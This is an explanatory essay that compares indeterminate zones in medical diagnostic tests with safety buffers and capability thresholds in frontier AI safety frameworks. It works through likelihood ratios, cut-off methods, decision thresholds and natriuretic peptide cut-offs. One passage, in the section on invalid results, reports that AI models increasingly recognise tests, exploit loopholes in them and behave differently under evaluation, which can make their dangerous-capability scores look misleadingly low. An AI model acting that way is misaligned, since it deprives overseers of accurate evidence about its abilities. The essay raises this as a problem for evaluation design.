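# Indeterminate results in medical diagnosis and safety buffers in frontier AI frameworks

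## Why some test results are neither positive nor negative

Many diagnostic tests have three possible outcomes. A positive result lets a doctor rule a disease in, a negative result lets the doctor rule it out, and an indeterminate result does neither. Indeterminate results fall in a range where the test cannot reliably distinguish people who have the disease from people who do not. Clinicians call this range the indeterminate zone, or the gray zone. Companies that build advanced AI models have run into a related difficulty when testing new models for dangerous abilities, and some of their safety rules now include an intermediate level.

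A patient comes to a hospital suddenly short of breath. The doctor suspects heart failure and orders a blood test for B-type natriuretic peptide (BNP), a hormone that a strained heart releases in larger amounts. *Diagnostic accuracy studies* (Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues, 2013) lists one set of limits for this test. A value below 167 nanograms per liter (the rule-out cut-off) counts as no heart failure, and a value above 462 (the rule-in cut-off) counts as heart failure. This patient's result is 300, which falls between the two cut-offs, so the doctor still does not know whether the patient has heart failure. The result does not mean that the patient has a mild case.

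OpenAI was in a similar position in August 2026 with Astra, a model it had not yet released. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber ability. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. The company tightened its security, paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements, and kept testing. The doubt lasted about a month. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests, on September 3. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), Astra had by then found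 unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and an operating-system kernel, and had built working exploits for them.

### The basic terms, from one table of counts

To find out how good a test is, researchers give it to a group of patients and compare its results with the patients' true condition, which they must establish some other way. In *The Evaluation and Expansion of Methodologies Relating to the Reporting and Analyses*, a doctoral thesis on intermediate results, Shinkins reserves "gold standard" for a method that reveals the true condition, such as an autopsy. Usually no such method is available, so researchers use a reference standard, which is the best method they have but may itself sometimes be wrong.

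The counts below come from a hospital study of CT urography, a scan of the urinary tract, as a test for bladder cancer. Shinkins and colleagues reprint them. The last column is calculated by dividing the counts.

| Scan result | Cancer present | Cancer absent | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 130 | 1 | about 526 |
| Inconclusive | 10 | 101 | 0.40 |
| Negative | 8 | 497 | 0.07 |
| Total | 148 | 599 | |

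Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Both are defined for two outcomes, so somebody has to decide whether to count the inconclusive results in the middle row as positive or negative. In this study, the scan was a possible replacement for examining the bladder with a flexible camera. Patients with an inconclusive scan would have needed a further, more invasive examination, so it makes sense to count them as positive. Sensitivity is then 140 out of 148, or 95%, and specificity is 497 out of 599, or 83%.

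Predictive values measure how often a positive or negative result is correct. Of the 242 people with a positive scan, 140 had cancer, a positive predictive value of 58%. Of the 505 with a negative scan, 497 did not have cancer, a negative predictive value of 98%. These values also depend on how common the cancer is among the patients tested. About 20% of these patients had bladder cancer. In a clinic where only 2% did, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 10%.

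The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a result is in people with the condition than in people without it. A ratio far above 1 is evidence for disease, a ratio far below 1 is evidence against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the probability unchanged. The figure of 526 for a positive scan rests on a single false positive, so its exact size means little. In the middle row, about 7% of the cancer patients had an inconclusive scan, against 17% of the others, which gives a ratio of 0.40. An inconclusive scan in this clinic therefore lowered the chance of cancer from 20% to 9%, but that is still far too high to send someone home.

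Feinstein's *On the sensitivity, specificity, and discrimination of diagnostic tests* traces the two-outcome terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" to a 1947 paper by Yerushalmy. Objections to classifying every result as positive or negative came later. In *Intermediate, indeterminate, and uninterpretable diagnostic test results*, Simel, Feussner and colleagues (1987) complained that researchers either dropped patients with such results from their studies or put them in the wrong cells of the table, and proposed a table with six cells instead of four. In 1990 Feinstein, a physician and epidemiologist at Yale, argued that binary models were inadequate for the three-zone decisions that clinicians make. In *The Clinical Relevance of Methods for Handling Inconclusive Medical Test Results*, Landsheer (2018) credits Simel's group and Feinstein with early proposals for a table that has a row for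 uncertain results.

### What a frontier safety framework is

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer of leading AI models states which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, place "if-then commitments" at the center of these documents. Under such a commitment, the developer applies stated protections if a model reaches a stated level of ability, called the capability threshold. The protections, or safeguards, include security to keep outsiders from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and deployment measures to keep users from misusing the model. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of twelve companies' policies in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*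 (2025). The most common concerns were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

OpenAI's framework, for example, ties safeguards to two thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of danger. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated its July 2026 models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but below High in AI self-improvement. Companies revise these frameworks often. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and version 3.4 took effect in July 2026. Most such commitments are voluntary, although California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework that defines thresholds.

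### Overlap, noise and change

A result can fall close to a line for three different reasons, and what a tester should do about it depends on the reason.

One reason is that the test scores of people with a disease overlap with those of people without it. When the two groups' scores are plotted as curves, the curves almost always overlap, according to Landsheer, who adds that near the point where they cross, a diagnosis is no better than a coin flip. The overlap comes from patients' bodies as much as from instruments. Even if a laboratory measured the breathless patient's BNP with no error, a value of 300 would still occur both in people with heart failure and in people without it. Repeating the test does not help because, as Shinkins and colleagues write, the second result should be the same as the first, apart from measurement error and changes in the patient over time.

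Another reason is measurement error, or noise, which matters most near a cut-off, where a small error can change the result. *Analytical Validation of a DNA Methylation Biomarker Test* (Ghosal, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that looks for chemical marks on DNA from the esophagus, as a sign of a condition that can lead to cancer. The company that sells the test ran 77 patient samples through an older and a newer version of its procedure, and the two versions disagreed on three. In all three, the level of the mark on one gene was 1.1% or 1.2%, against a cut-off of 1.0%. The versions disagreed even though the newer one measures every sample three times and takes the majority result. Repetition is still the right remedy for noise, since random errors tend to cancel, but a sample very close to the cut-off may need many repeats.

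The last reason is that the patient or AI model can change after the test. A result can be accurate on the day and out of date by the next test. Diseases progress, and developers train AI models further, connect them to better tools, or replace them with stronger successors. A more accurate test would not solve this problem.

### Why a zone is not a buffer

Medical tests have an indeterminate zone mostly because scores are noisy and those of people with and without the disease overlap. In *A grey zone for quantitative diagnostic and screening tests*, Coste and Pouchot (2003) worked out that the zone's width depends on how far apart the two groups' average scores are, how much scores vary (for biological reasons and through measurement), and how many false positives and false negatives the doctor can accept. Methods for turning these factors into cut-offs differ, but the factors don't include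 how fast the disease progresses or how long the patient will wait for the next test.

Some AI frameworks set a warning level below the capability threshold, mainly for a reason not on that list, which is that models improve between tests and while developers build safeguards. A warning only at the capability threshold would come too late. The distance between the two levels is the safety buffer, and it must be larger when models improve faster. Google DeepMind's framework, for instance, includes "early warning evaluations" with their own alert thresholds.

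If both kinds of test became perfect, with no overlap between groups and no noise, the indeterminate zone in medicine would disappear, because every patient would get a correct yes or no. But the safety buffer would be needed just as much, because a model that is below the threshold today could still be above it in three months.

A place in the middle therefore means different things in the two settings. The condition of the patient with a BNP of 300 is unknown. A model inside a buffer may be known to be below the threshold but close to it. OpenAI once described an early version of its research tool, deep research, as "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI was describing where the model stood and where its successors were heading, without expressing uncertainty.

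Two consecutive Anthropic models illustrate both situations. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need the stricter protections it calls the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard, but it used buffer reasoning and began to prepare them anyway. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company did so because it expected coming models to face a growing risk of reaching the threshold. With the next model, Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether the stricter protections were needed, and it released the model under them. This case is much closer to the doctor's problem, as is OpenAI's August statement about Astra. More testing could have settled the question for Opus 4, and Anthropic said that it might remove or adjust the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold. For Sonnet 3.7, the company already had its answer but lacked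 time before the next model.

Anthropic's policy at the time covered both cases with one rule. The stricter protections applied if a model had reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. A model could therefore trigger the rule because its developer knew it was close to the threshold or because its developer did not know how close it was, and the rule did not distinguish between the two.

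The division is imperfect on both sides. Shinkins and colleagues include a medical example based on the estimated filtration rate, a measure of kidney function, in diabetic patients with kidney disease. At 60 or above, the doctor monitors the patient once a year, and below 30, the doctor refers the patient to a specialist. They label the range from 30 to 59 inconclusive. A patient at 45 is closer to a model in a buffer than to the breathless patient, because the doctor knows roughly how well the kidneys work and is watching for decline. On the AI side, the buffer below a threshold also protects against some measurement error. Evaluators have to work to bring out the most that a model can do (elicitation), and if they fall short, the model's true ability is higher than its score.

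### Results that are not results

The results discussed so far came from tests that worked, and failed tests belong in a different category. Shinkins and colleagues call a result valid but inconclusive when the test ran properly and the result fell between positive and negative. They call it invalid when the result is missing or uninterpretable, for example because bacteria contaminated the urine sample, the smear picked up none of the cells it needed, or the appendix lay where the ultrasound could not show it. The esophagus test failed in this way in 3–6% of samples, which had too little DNA or DNA of poor quality, and the usual response is to collect a new sample. The three samples that hovered around 1.0% were not among these failures.

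Simel and colleagues called a result "intermediate" if its likelihood ratio lies between those of a negative and a positive result, and "indeterminate" if its ratio is about 1, which means it barely changes the probability of disease. The inconclusive bladder scans, with a likelihood ratio of 0.40, were intermediate by these definitions, but many later studies use the two words interchangeably. Simel and colleagues also put uninterpretable results in the same table row as intermediate and indeterminate ones, whereas Shinkins and colleagues leave them out of the table and want researchers to report them separately, with their causes.

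The causes matter because test failures are not always random. In one study of heart valves, ultrasound images were harder to read when the valves were heavily calcified, so a failed test was itself some evidence of heavy calcification.

AI evaluations can be contaminated much as medical samples can, and the problem may be harder to spot. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. If a model recognizes a test and behaves differently because of it, the test fails the minimum conditions for adequacy, so a low score is neither a borderline result nor a negative one. A laboratory can often see that a urine culture has gone wrong, but a compromised evaluation can produce an ordinary-looking low score, which a developer may then record as evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability. As with the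 calcified valves, the failure may be informative, because a model that can tell when it is being tested has shown a kind of competence that the score doesn't reflect.

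## Setting two cut-offs instead of one

A laboratory that wants to report positive, negative and indeterminate results has to choose two cut-offs. Moving them further apart makes the positive and negative results more reliable but leaves more patients without an answer. Doctors seem to find the middle category worth having. When Shinkins asked 202 general practitioners about guidance for suspected appendicitis, 74% preferred separate rule-in and rule-out cut-offs to a single one. Deciding where to put the cut-offs is harder. On one set of 510 heart patients, one published method put 43% of the patients in the indeterminate zone and another put 8% there.

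### Starting from the certainty a doctor needs

*A grey zone for quantitative diagnostic and screening tests*, by Coste and Pouchot, proposed a method that starts from the decision the test result has to support. The doctor estimates how likely the disease is before the test (the prior), then chooses a probability high enough to accept the diagnosis and another low enough to dismiss it. Those three numbers determine how strong the evidence must be for either conclusion.

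The calculation uses odds, meaning the probability of having the disease divided by the probability of not having it. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after a test equal the odds before the test times the likelihood ratio of the result. So the likelihood ratio a doctor needs is the target odds divided by the odds before the test.

Suppose the prior probability is 40%, which is odds of 0.667. A doctor who will accept the diagnosis at 90% needs odds of 9, which requires a likelihood ratio of at least 13.5 (9 divided by 0.667). A doctor who will dismiss it at 2% needs odds of 0.0204, which requires a likelihood ratio of 0.03 or less. The last step is to find in the test data the rule-in cut-off, above which results have a ratio of at least 13.5, and the rule-out cut-off, below which they have a ratio of 0.03 or less.

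With a prior of 10%, the same targets require likelihood ratios of 81 and 0.18. Both are six times higher than before, so ruling in takes stronger evidence, ruling out takes weaker evidence, and both cut-offs move up the scale. Cut-offs set this way suit a particular kind of clinic, so a general practice can't simply adopt a hospital's pair.

One target can also be stricter than the other. In Coste and Pouchot's example of iron deficiency in children, which Landsheer reworks, a missed case has serious consequences, so the probability of disease must fall to 0.1% before a doctor rules it out. Treating a healthy child does little harm, so a probability of 70% is enough to accept the diagnosis. If the prior probability is 10%, accepting the diagnosis requires a likelihood ratio of 21 and ruling it out requires one of 0.009. The test was only moderately good, and 88% of the 210 children fell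 between the two cut-offs.

The likelihood ratios in this method describe everybody on one side of a cut-off, and a patient just past the line has weaker evidence than that group as a whole. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Availability and threshold of the vasoactive-inotropic score for predicting early extubation*, scored 379 patients after heart valve surgery by how much medication their circulation needed, to predict who would still need a breathing tube after eight hours. In their data, scores above 17.5 have a likelihood ratio of about 23 as a group, but scores between 17.5 and 18.5 have a ratio of only about 7. The 7 is rough because that band holds only two patients who came off the tube early. A doctor who wants 90% certainty for each patient, and not just on average, has to set the rule-in cut-off higher.

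Sometimes the method finds no cut-off. Shinkins tried it on children who came to a British hospital with a suspected serious infection, using three common blood tests, a prior of 45%, and targets of 90% to rule infection in and 10% to rule it out. No result on any of the tests was low enough to rule infection out. Even the lowest white blood cell counts, which came closest, left a 22% chance of infection. That test's indeterminate zone held 93% of the children, with the rest above the rule-in cut-off. This looks more like a correct finding about the tests than a fault in the method, though Shinkins counts it as a key limitation of the method. A more practical problem is that likelihood ratios fluctuate where data are sparse. For the white cell count, the curve crossed the required ratio twice, and Shinkins had to adopt a rule for which crossing to use.

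### Fixing sensitivity and specificity

The two-graph ROC (receiver operating characteristic) method, which Greiner introduced in 1995, does not use the prior. The researcher plots sensitivity and specificity as two curves against the test score. The rule-out cut-off goes where sensitivity is 95%, so that 5% of people with the disease score below it. The rule-in cut-off goes where specificity is 95%, so that 5% of people without the disease score above it. Some researchers use 90% instead.

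Researchers can easily set two cut-offs this way for almost any test, because they can always reach 95% sensitivity by lowering the cut-off far enough. The exception is a test so good that a single cut-off meets both targets. Zhao and colleagues used 5% error limits of this kind and found that 187 of their 379 patients (49%) fell between the two cut-offs.

But a cut-off that always exists may not mean much. Targets of 90% gave a rule-out cut-off to the white cell count, which had failed Shinkins's other trial, and shrank the indeterminate zone from 93% of the children to 62%. About 50 children scored below the new cut-off. The tested group included 234 children with a serious infection, and the 90% sensitivity target placed 10% of them, or about 23, below the cut-off. So nearly half of the children whom the test had supposedly cleared were seriously ill. The sensitivity target limits how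 many sick children fall below the cut-off, but it doesn't require that many more healthy children fall there too. The likelihood ratio of a result below the cut-off was 0.50, which means that such a result only halved the odds of a serious infection.

The targets also may no longer hold once people in the zone are excluded. Landsheer applied the method to a blood enzyme that helps to identify women who carry the gene for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, with data on 75 carriers and 134 non-carriers. As intended, only 5% of non-carriers scored above the rule-in cut-off and so got a wrong answer. But 65% of non-carriers fell in the zone, which left only 35% with any answer. Specificity among those with an answer was therefore 86%, not 95%.

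The two targets can differ. Levecke, Coffeng and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of the required performance*, studied how accurate a test for intestinal worms must be to guide deworming programs, which treat more or less often depending on how common infection is. They allowed a 5% chance of cutting treatment too early and a 25% chance of treating too often, because cutting too early lets infection return. For a decision line at 50% of the population infected, a survey of 500 people and a test with 80% sensitivity and specificity, the zone ran from 47.2% to 55.8%. It extends about twice as far above the line as below it because above the line the error to avoid is cutting treatment too early.

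### Marking the scores that barely discriminate

Landsheer's own method, the uncertain interval, starts at the score where the curves for people with and without the disease cross, and widens the interval on both sides. By default, it stops when sensitivity and specificity inside the interval reach 55%. Among people who score inside the interval, 55% of those with the disease are then above the crossing point and 55% of those without the disease are below it, so a doctor who used these scores to diagnose would do slightly better than chance.

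The method needs no prior, but the calculation is harder. It either assumes that scores in both groups follow bell curves, after a mathematical transformation if necessary, or uses a rougher version without that assumption. The method also doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy for results outside the interval.

In *Measurement of Uncertainty in Prediction of No-Reflow Phenomenon*, Ozturk, Esenboga and colleagues (2023) compared this method with Coste and Pouchot's on the 510 heart patients mentioned earlier. Doctors had reopened a blocked artery in each patient, but in 110 of them blood still did not flow properly. The test was an index calculated from blood cell counts. The table shows the share of patients who fell in the zone in this study and in Landsheer's two examples.

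| | Coste–Pouchot | Two-graph ROC | Uncertain interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user chooses | Prior, and the probabilities for accepting and dismissing | Sensitivity and specificity | How poorly scores in the zone may discriminate |
| Iron deficiency | 88% | 72% | 39% |
| Muscular dystrophy carriers | 42% | 53% | 20% |
| Blood flow after a heart attack | 43% | – | 8% |

The uncertain interval is the narrowest each time. The targets that the user picks determine which of the other two methods is wider.

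Counts calculated from the heart study's percentages show how many patients on each side of the zone had poor flow. Ozturk and colleagues wanted a positive result to mean at least a 60% chance of poor flow and a negative result to mean at most 5%. With Coste and Pouchot's cut-offs, 65 of the 107 patients above the zone had poor flow (61%), as did 9 of the 183 below it (5%). With the uncertain interval, the figures were 74 of 139 (53%) and 27 of 331 (8%). This narrower zone left 180 fewer patients without an answer, but the number wrongly cleared tripled from 9 to 27.

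Inside the uncertain interval, 9 of 40 patients (22.5%) had poor flow, almost the same as the 21.6% in the whole group. Doctors could therefore learn practically nothing from a result there, and the method is meant to find such results. Inside Coste and Pouchot's zone the rate was 16%, so those results carried some information, but too little to meet the targets.

Landsheer prefers to judge the methods by yield, the share of all patients who get a correct answer. In the muscular dystrophy data, yield was 68% for the uncertain interval, 51% for Coste and Pouchot's method and 42% for two-graph ROC. Narrow zones score better on this measure almost automatically. A single cut-off with no zone was right for 83% of the same women, so by yield alone it would be best to have no zone. Among women who got an answer, accuracy was 85% with the uncertain interval and 89% with either of the others. Whether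 four points of accuracy justify leaving another fifth or third of the women without an answer depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which none of these statistics measure.

Landsheer also seems to understate how much it matters whether Coste and Pouchot's cut-offs are placed by likelihood ratios or by an equivalent sensitivity and specificity. Landsheer used sensitivity and specificity, aiming for 95% and 5%, and got 90% and 7%. Ozturk and colleagues used likelihood ratios and met their targets.

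All three methods need scores from many people whose true condition is known. An AI developer usually has only a handful of models, and for the abilities that matter most it has no reference standard for telling which are truly dangerous. It can't draw the two curves, so it can't use these methods directly. Working from probabilities and consequences needs less data, although someone still has to estimate both.

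### Where the target probabilities come from

Coste and Pouchot's method turns probabilities such as 2% and 90% into cut-offs, but it doesn't determine those probabilities, which should depend on the consequences of the decision. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two extremes: doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but they want near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

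Pauker and Kassirer put this into formulas in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Let B be the benefit of treating someone who has the disease, H the harm of treating someone who does not, and c the cost of a test, including any harm it does, all in the same units. Let p be the probability of disease. Compared with doing nothing, treating at once gains p × B and loses (1 − p) × H on average. The gain equals the loss when p is H ÷ (H + B). If H is 1 and B is 9, treating is better than doing nothing when the probability of disease is above 10%.

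A test adds a third option, which is to test and treat only if the result is positive. This gains p × sensitivity × B, loses (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) × H to false positives, and costs c. Setting that equal to the value of doing nothing gives the testing threshold, below which the doctor should neither test nor treat:

((1 − specificity) × H + c) ÷ ((1 − specificity) × H + sensitivity × B)

Setting it equal to the value of treating at once gives the test-treatment threshold, above which the doctor should treat without testing:

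(specificity × H − c) ÷ (specificity × H + (1 − sensitivity) × B)

Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2015), in *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*, set up the same three-way comparison with a separate term for the harm of the test.

If a test has 90% sensitivity and specificity and a cost of 0.05, and H and B are still 1 and 9, the testing threshold is 0.15 ÷ 8.2, or about 2%, and the test-treatment threshold is 0.85 ÷ 1.8, or about 47%. Below 2% or above 47%, the result would not change what the doctor does, or would change it too rarely to justify the test. At a probability of 60%, a negative result would only lower it to 14%, which is still above the 10% at which treatment is worthwhile. At 1%, a positive result would only raise it to 8%.

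A more accurate test widens the range and a more expensive one narrows it. If this test were free, the range would run from 1.2% to 50%. At a cost of 0.72, the thresholds would meet at 10% and no patient would be worth testing. Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013), in *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, found a real case of this in rural Burkina Faso. In the rainy season, a feverish patient aged five or over had a 25% chance of having malaria. When they counted only deaths, the rapid test was worth doing if the chance of malaria was between 3% and 61%, so such a patient should have it. When they added the price of the test and the recommended drugs, the range vanished, because the test cost €0.71 but would have been worth at most €0.64.

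Even a perfectly accurate test can be the wrong choice if the test itself is risky. In *Clinical decision theory* (1995), Habbema considers a patient who may have a blood clot in a deep vein. Treatment lowers the risk of death by 8 percentage points if there is a clot and raises it by 1 point if there is not, so without further tests the doctor should treat when the probability of a clot is above 11%. An X-ray of the veins, which Habbema assumes is always right, kills 0.2% of patients, so it is worth doing only when the probability of a clot is between 2.5% and 80%.

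### Putting costs into the cut-offs

These thresholds supply the probabilities that Coste and Pouchot's method needs. Suppose a doctor has a cheap first test and can follow up with the test from the worked example. After the first test, the doctor should dismiss the disease if its probability is below 2%, treat if it is above 47%, and order the follow-up in between. With a prior of 40%, treating without the follow-up requires a likelihood ratio of only 1.3, compared with 13.5 for a 90% target. The rule-out requirement stays at about 0.03. "Ruling in" here means only that treatment is the better choice, even though the disease may still be less likely than not. Since the thresholds apply to one patient at a time, the doctor should use the likelihood ratio for that patient's exact score, not the average for everyone beyond the cut-off.

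Choosing cut-offs without weighing the consequences still implies a judgment about them. Targets of 2% and 90%, for instance, would be right if a perfect follow-up test were a tenth as bad as an unneeded treatment, and if treatment helped a sick person five times as much as it harmed a healthy one. A doctor who picks those targets because they sound cautious is acting as if something like that were true. Targets of 95% sensitivity and specificity also imply such assumptions. Shinkins adds that neither Coste and Pouchot's method nor two-graph ROC accounts for the consequences of being in the zone. A child with an unclear result may go home with advice on when to return, and if the infection turns out to be serious, the delay can be fatal. A zone is worth having only if the mistakes it prevents would be worse than waiting or testing again.

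The main objection is that these harms are not the same for every patient. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews a study in which South African clinicians decided what to do for hypothetical patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. Their choices implied treating a stable hospital patient when the probability of tuberculosis was above 80%, and an unstable one when it was above 3%. With a rapid DNA test available, the range for testing was 8% to 97% for the stable patient and 0.08% to 23% for the unstable one. At a probability of 30%, the stable patient should have the test and the unstable one should have the drugs immediately, so no single pair of cut-offs suits both. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* points out that the threshold also moves when a patient improves or deteriorates, so the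 harms can change even for one person.

Doctors also weigh harms differently from the formulas. For tuberculosis, the treatment threshold calculated in the studies that de Rooij and colleagues review is around 2–3%, but most physicians said they would not treat below 20–50%. One reason may be that doctors mind the harm they cause by treating more than the harm they allow by not treating. In a Rwandan study, adding cost and this kind of regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, still far below the 52.5% participants gave by intuition. Tsalatsanis and colleagues build regret into the formulas and conclude that thresholds will differ between doctors who have the same evidence. *The threshold model revisited* considers cases where the probability of disease and the benefit of treatment are linked, whereas the standard formulas treat them as independent.

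The objection is a good argument against printing one pair of cut-offs as if it followed from the test alone, but a weaker one against weighing benefits and harms, because a fixed pair applies one unstated weighting to every patient. A laboratory can publish cut-offs for a few kinds of patient, or report likelihood ratios for several bands of scores and let doctors apply their own thresholds. A rough estimate of the ratio of benefit to harm is often enough. Habbema notes that if the ratio in the clot example is between 5 and 15, the treatment threshold is between about 6% and 16%. Doctors who disagree about the ratio within those limits will still agree not to treat a patient with a 3% chance of a clot and to treat one with a 40% chance.

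### How clear-cut cases shrink the zone

Even when people agree on how to weigh the possible errors, the cut-offs depend on which patients were studied. It is convenient to compare people who are plainly ill with people who are plainly well, but this makes the zone between the cut-offs look narrower than it will be in a clinic. According to Coste and Pouchot, the zone narrows as the two groups' average scores move further apart. Leaving out mild cases raises the ill group's average, and leaving out patients with other illnesses that affect the same marker lowers the other group's average, so the gap widens.

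A simple model gives a rough size for the effect. It assumes that scores in both groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and that researchers set the cut-offs at 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The rule-out cut-off is then 1.645 below the average of the ill, and the rule-in cut-off is 1.645 above the average of the well, so the zone's width is 3.29 minus the distance between the averages. If the study uses clear-cut cases and the averages are 3 apart, the zone is 0.29 wide and holds 4% of patients. If the averages are only 2 apart among ordinary patients, the zone should be 1.29 wide and hold 31%.

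The clinic won't see that wider zone if it keeps using the published cut-offs. Suppose the averages have moved toward each other by equal amounts. Only 7% of the clinic's patients then fall between the old cut-offs. About 13% of ill patients now score below the rule-out cut-off, compared with the 5% expected from the study, and about 13% of well patients score above the rule-in cut-off. Most of the patients who should have had an indeterminate result get a definite one, and many of those results are wrong.

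AI developers could make the same mistake by checking a new evaluation only on an old, weak model and an obviously capable one. Almost any test would separate those two. Developers need the test for models near the capability threshold, and comparing extremes doesn't show how the scores of models just below and just above it would overlap.

The usual remedy in medicine is to recruit every patient who arrives with the relevant symptoms, as the hospital in Shinkins's study did. Its panel of clinicians had to classify every child as having either "no or mild" infection or "intermediate or serious" infection, so the hard-to-classify cases stayed in the data. Comparing only healthy children with gravely ill ones would probably have made all three blood tests look better. Some selection remained, because doctors ordered the tests as part of routine care and did not order them for every child. Of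 all the children, 45% had an intermediate or serious infection, compared with 64% of those who had a white cell count. Cut-offs from those results fit the children whom doctors chose to test, and they may not fit the rest.

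## Ruling heart failure in or out with natriuretic peptides

Emergency doctors have used two natriuretic peptide cut-offs for heart failure for about twenty years, long enough to see how well they work in patients outside the original studies. A low result still rules out heart failure very reliably in a patient of 40, but from the age of 80 it is wrong about one time in nine, and few patients that old have a low result.

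### What the blood tests measure

When too much blood fills the heart, its muscle cells stretch, switch on the gene for BNP and make a precursor protein, which an enzyme cuts in two. One piece is BNP, a hormone that eases the load on the heart by making the kidneys excrete more salt and water and by lowering blood pressure. The other, NT-proBNP, has no known function, but laboratories can measure it too. *The Importance of Amino-terminal pro-Brain Natriuretic Peptide Testing in Clinical Cardiology* (Van Kimmenade, 2007) gives half-lives in the blood of 20 minutes for BNP and 60 to 120 minutes for NT-proBNP. The cut produces equal numbers of the two, but NT-proBNP clears more slowly, so it builds up to several times the concentration of BNP, and each test needs its own cut-offs. The usual unit is picograms per milliliter (pg/ml), which is the same as nanograms per liter.

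Both tests measure strain on the heart, and heart failure is only one cause of strain. *Biomarkers for the diagnosis and management of heart failure* (Castiglione, Aimo and colleagues, 2021) lists kidney disease, an irregular heartbeat, a blood clot in the lung, anemia and sepsis among the conditions that raise the two peptides. Obesity lowers them. Levels also rise with age, probably because older hearts are stiffer and older kidneys work less well.

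### The ICON cut-offs

The standard cut-offs for NT-proBNP come from the International Collaborative of NT-proBNP (ICON) study. It pooled data from 1,256 patients who came to emergency departments in Maastricht, Barcelona, Christchurch and Boston with sudden breathlessness. Acute heart failure was the final diagnosis in 720 of them (57%).

An earlier study of 600 breathless patients, PRIDE, proposed ruling heart failure out below 300 pg/ml, and ruling it in above 450 for patients under 50 and above 900 for everyone older. ICON kept the 300 and 450 cut-offs but split the older group, with a rule-in cut-off of 900 from age 50 to 75 and 1,800 after that. The rule-out cut-off is the same for everyone because people with acute heart failure rarely have less than 300 pg/ml at any age.

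If a 70-year-old has a result of 600, the doctor cannot rule heart failure out, because the result is above 300, or rule it in, because it is below 900. In a 45-year-old, the same result would rule heart failure in. The cut-offs change abruptly between age bands, so a result of 1,000 rules heart failure in at 75 but is indeterminate at 76. *A Novel N-Terminal Pro-B-Type Natriuretic Peptide Assay* (Belkin, Wussler and colleagues, 2025) gives lower cut-offs for obese patients. If the 70-year-old had a body mass index of 35 or more, the indeterminate zone would run from 150 to 450, and the result of 600 would rule heart failure in.

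*Development and validation of a decision support tool* (Lee, Doudesis and colleagues, 2022) tested these cut-offs on 10,369 patients with suspected acute heart failure, from 14 studies in 13 countries. The table gives the results for the three rule-in cut-offs. The likelihood ratios follow from the sensitivity and specificity.

| Age | Rule-in cut-off (pg/ml) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio above the cut-off | Share with heart failure, whole age group | Share with heart failure, above the cut-off |
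|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 450 | 91% | 88% | 7.5 | 16% | 61% |
| 50–75 | 900 | 83% | 81% | 4.4 | 38% | 74% |
| Over 75 | 1,800 | 79% | 73% | 2.9 | 57% | 80% |

A high result is much stronger evidence of heart failure in a young patient than in an old one, but it is wrong more often in young patients because so few of them have the condition. About two in five patients under 50 whom the test "rules in" do not have heart failure. All three likelihood ratios are well below the 13.5 needed for 90% certainty in the earlier worked example.

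The rule-out cut-off did better, with a sensitivity of 97%, and 95% of patients with a result below 300 did not have heart failure. But its specificity was only 49%, so about half of the patients without heart failure were also above 300.

### Patients between the cut-offs

According to Van Kimmenade, the ICON cut-offs let a doctor diagnose or exclude heart failure from the NT-proBNP result alone in 84% of patients, compared with 74% for BNP with a single pair of cut-offs at 100 and 500. In the larger collection, about 2,150 of the 10,369 patients (21%) had results between the NT-proBNP cut-offs, based on the counts reported by Lee and colleagues.

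About 30% of those patients had acute heart failure, compared with 5% of patients below the zone, 74% of those above it, and 44% of the whole group. A result in the zone is therefore weak evidence against heart failure, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.55, and counts as intermediate in Simel and colleagues' terms.

The other 70% were short of breath for other reasons. *Diagnostic and prognostic values of B-type natriuretic peptides (BNP)*, a review for emergency doctors, lists what to consider when a BNP result falls between 100 and 500: a left ventricle that was already weak, kidney failure, or strain on the right side of the heart from chronic lung disease or a clot in the lung. Belkin and colleagues studied 1,400 breathless patients at two Swiss hospitals, 656 of whom did not have acute heart failure. Of those, 35% had asthma or chronic obstructive lung disease, 21% had pneumonia and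 9% had a clot in the lung. These shares cover patients at every NT-proBNP level, so the mix inside the zone could differ. Clots may well be more common there because they raise the peptide.

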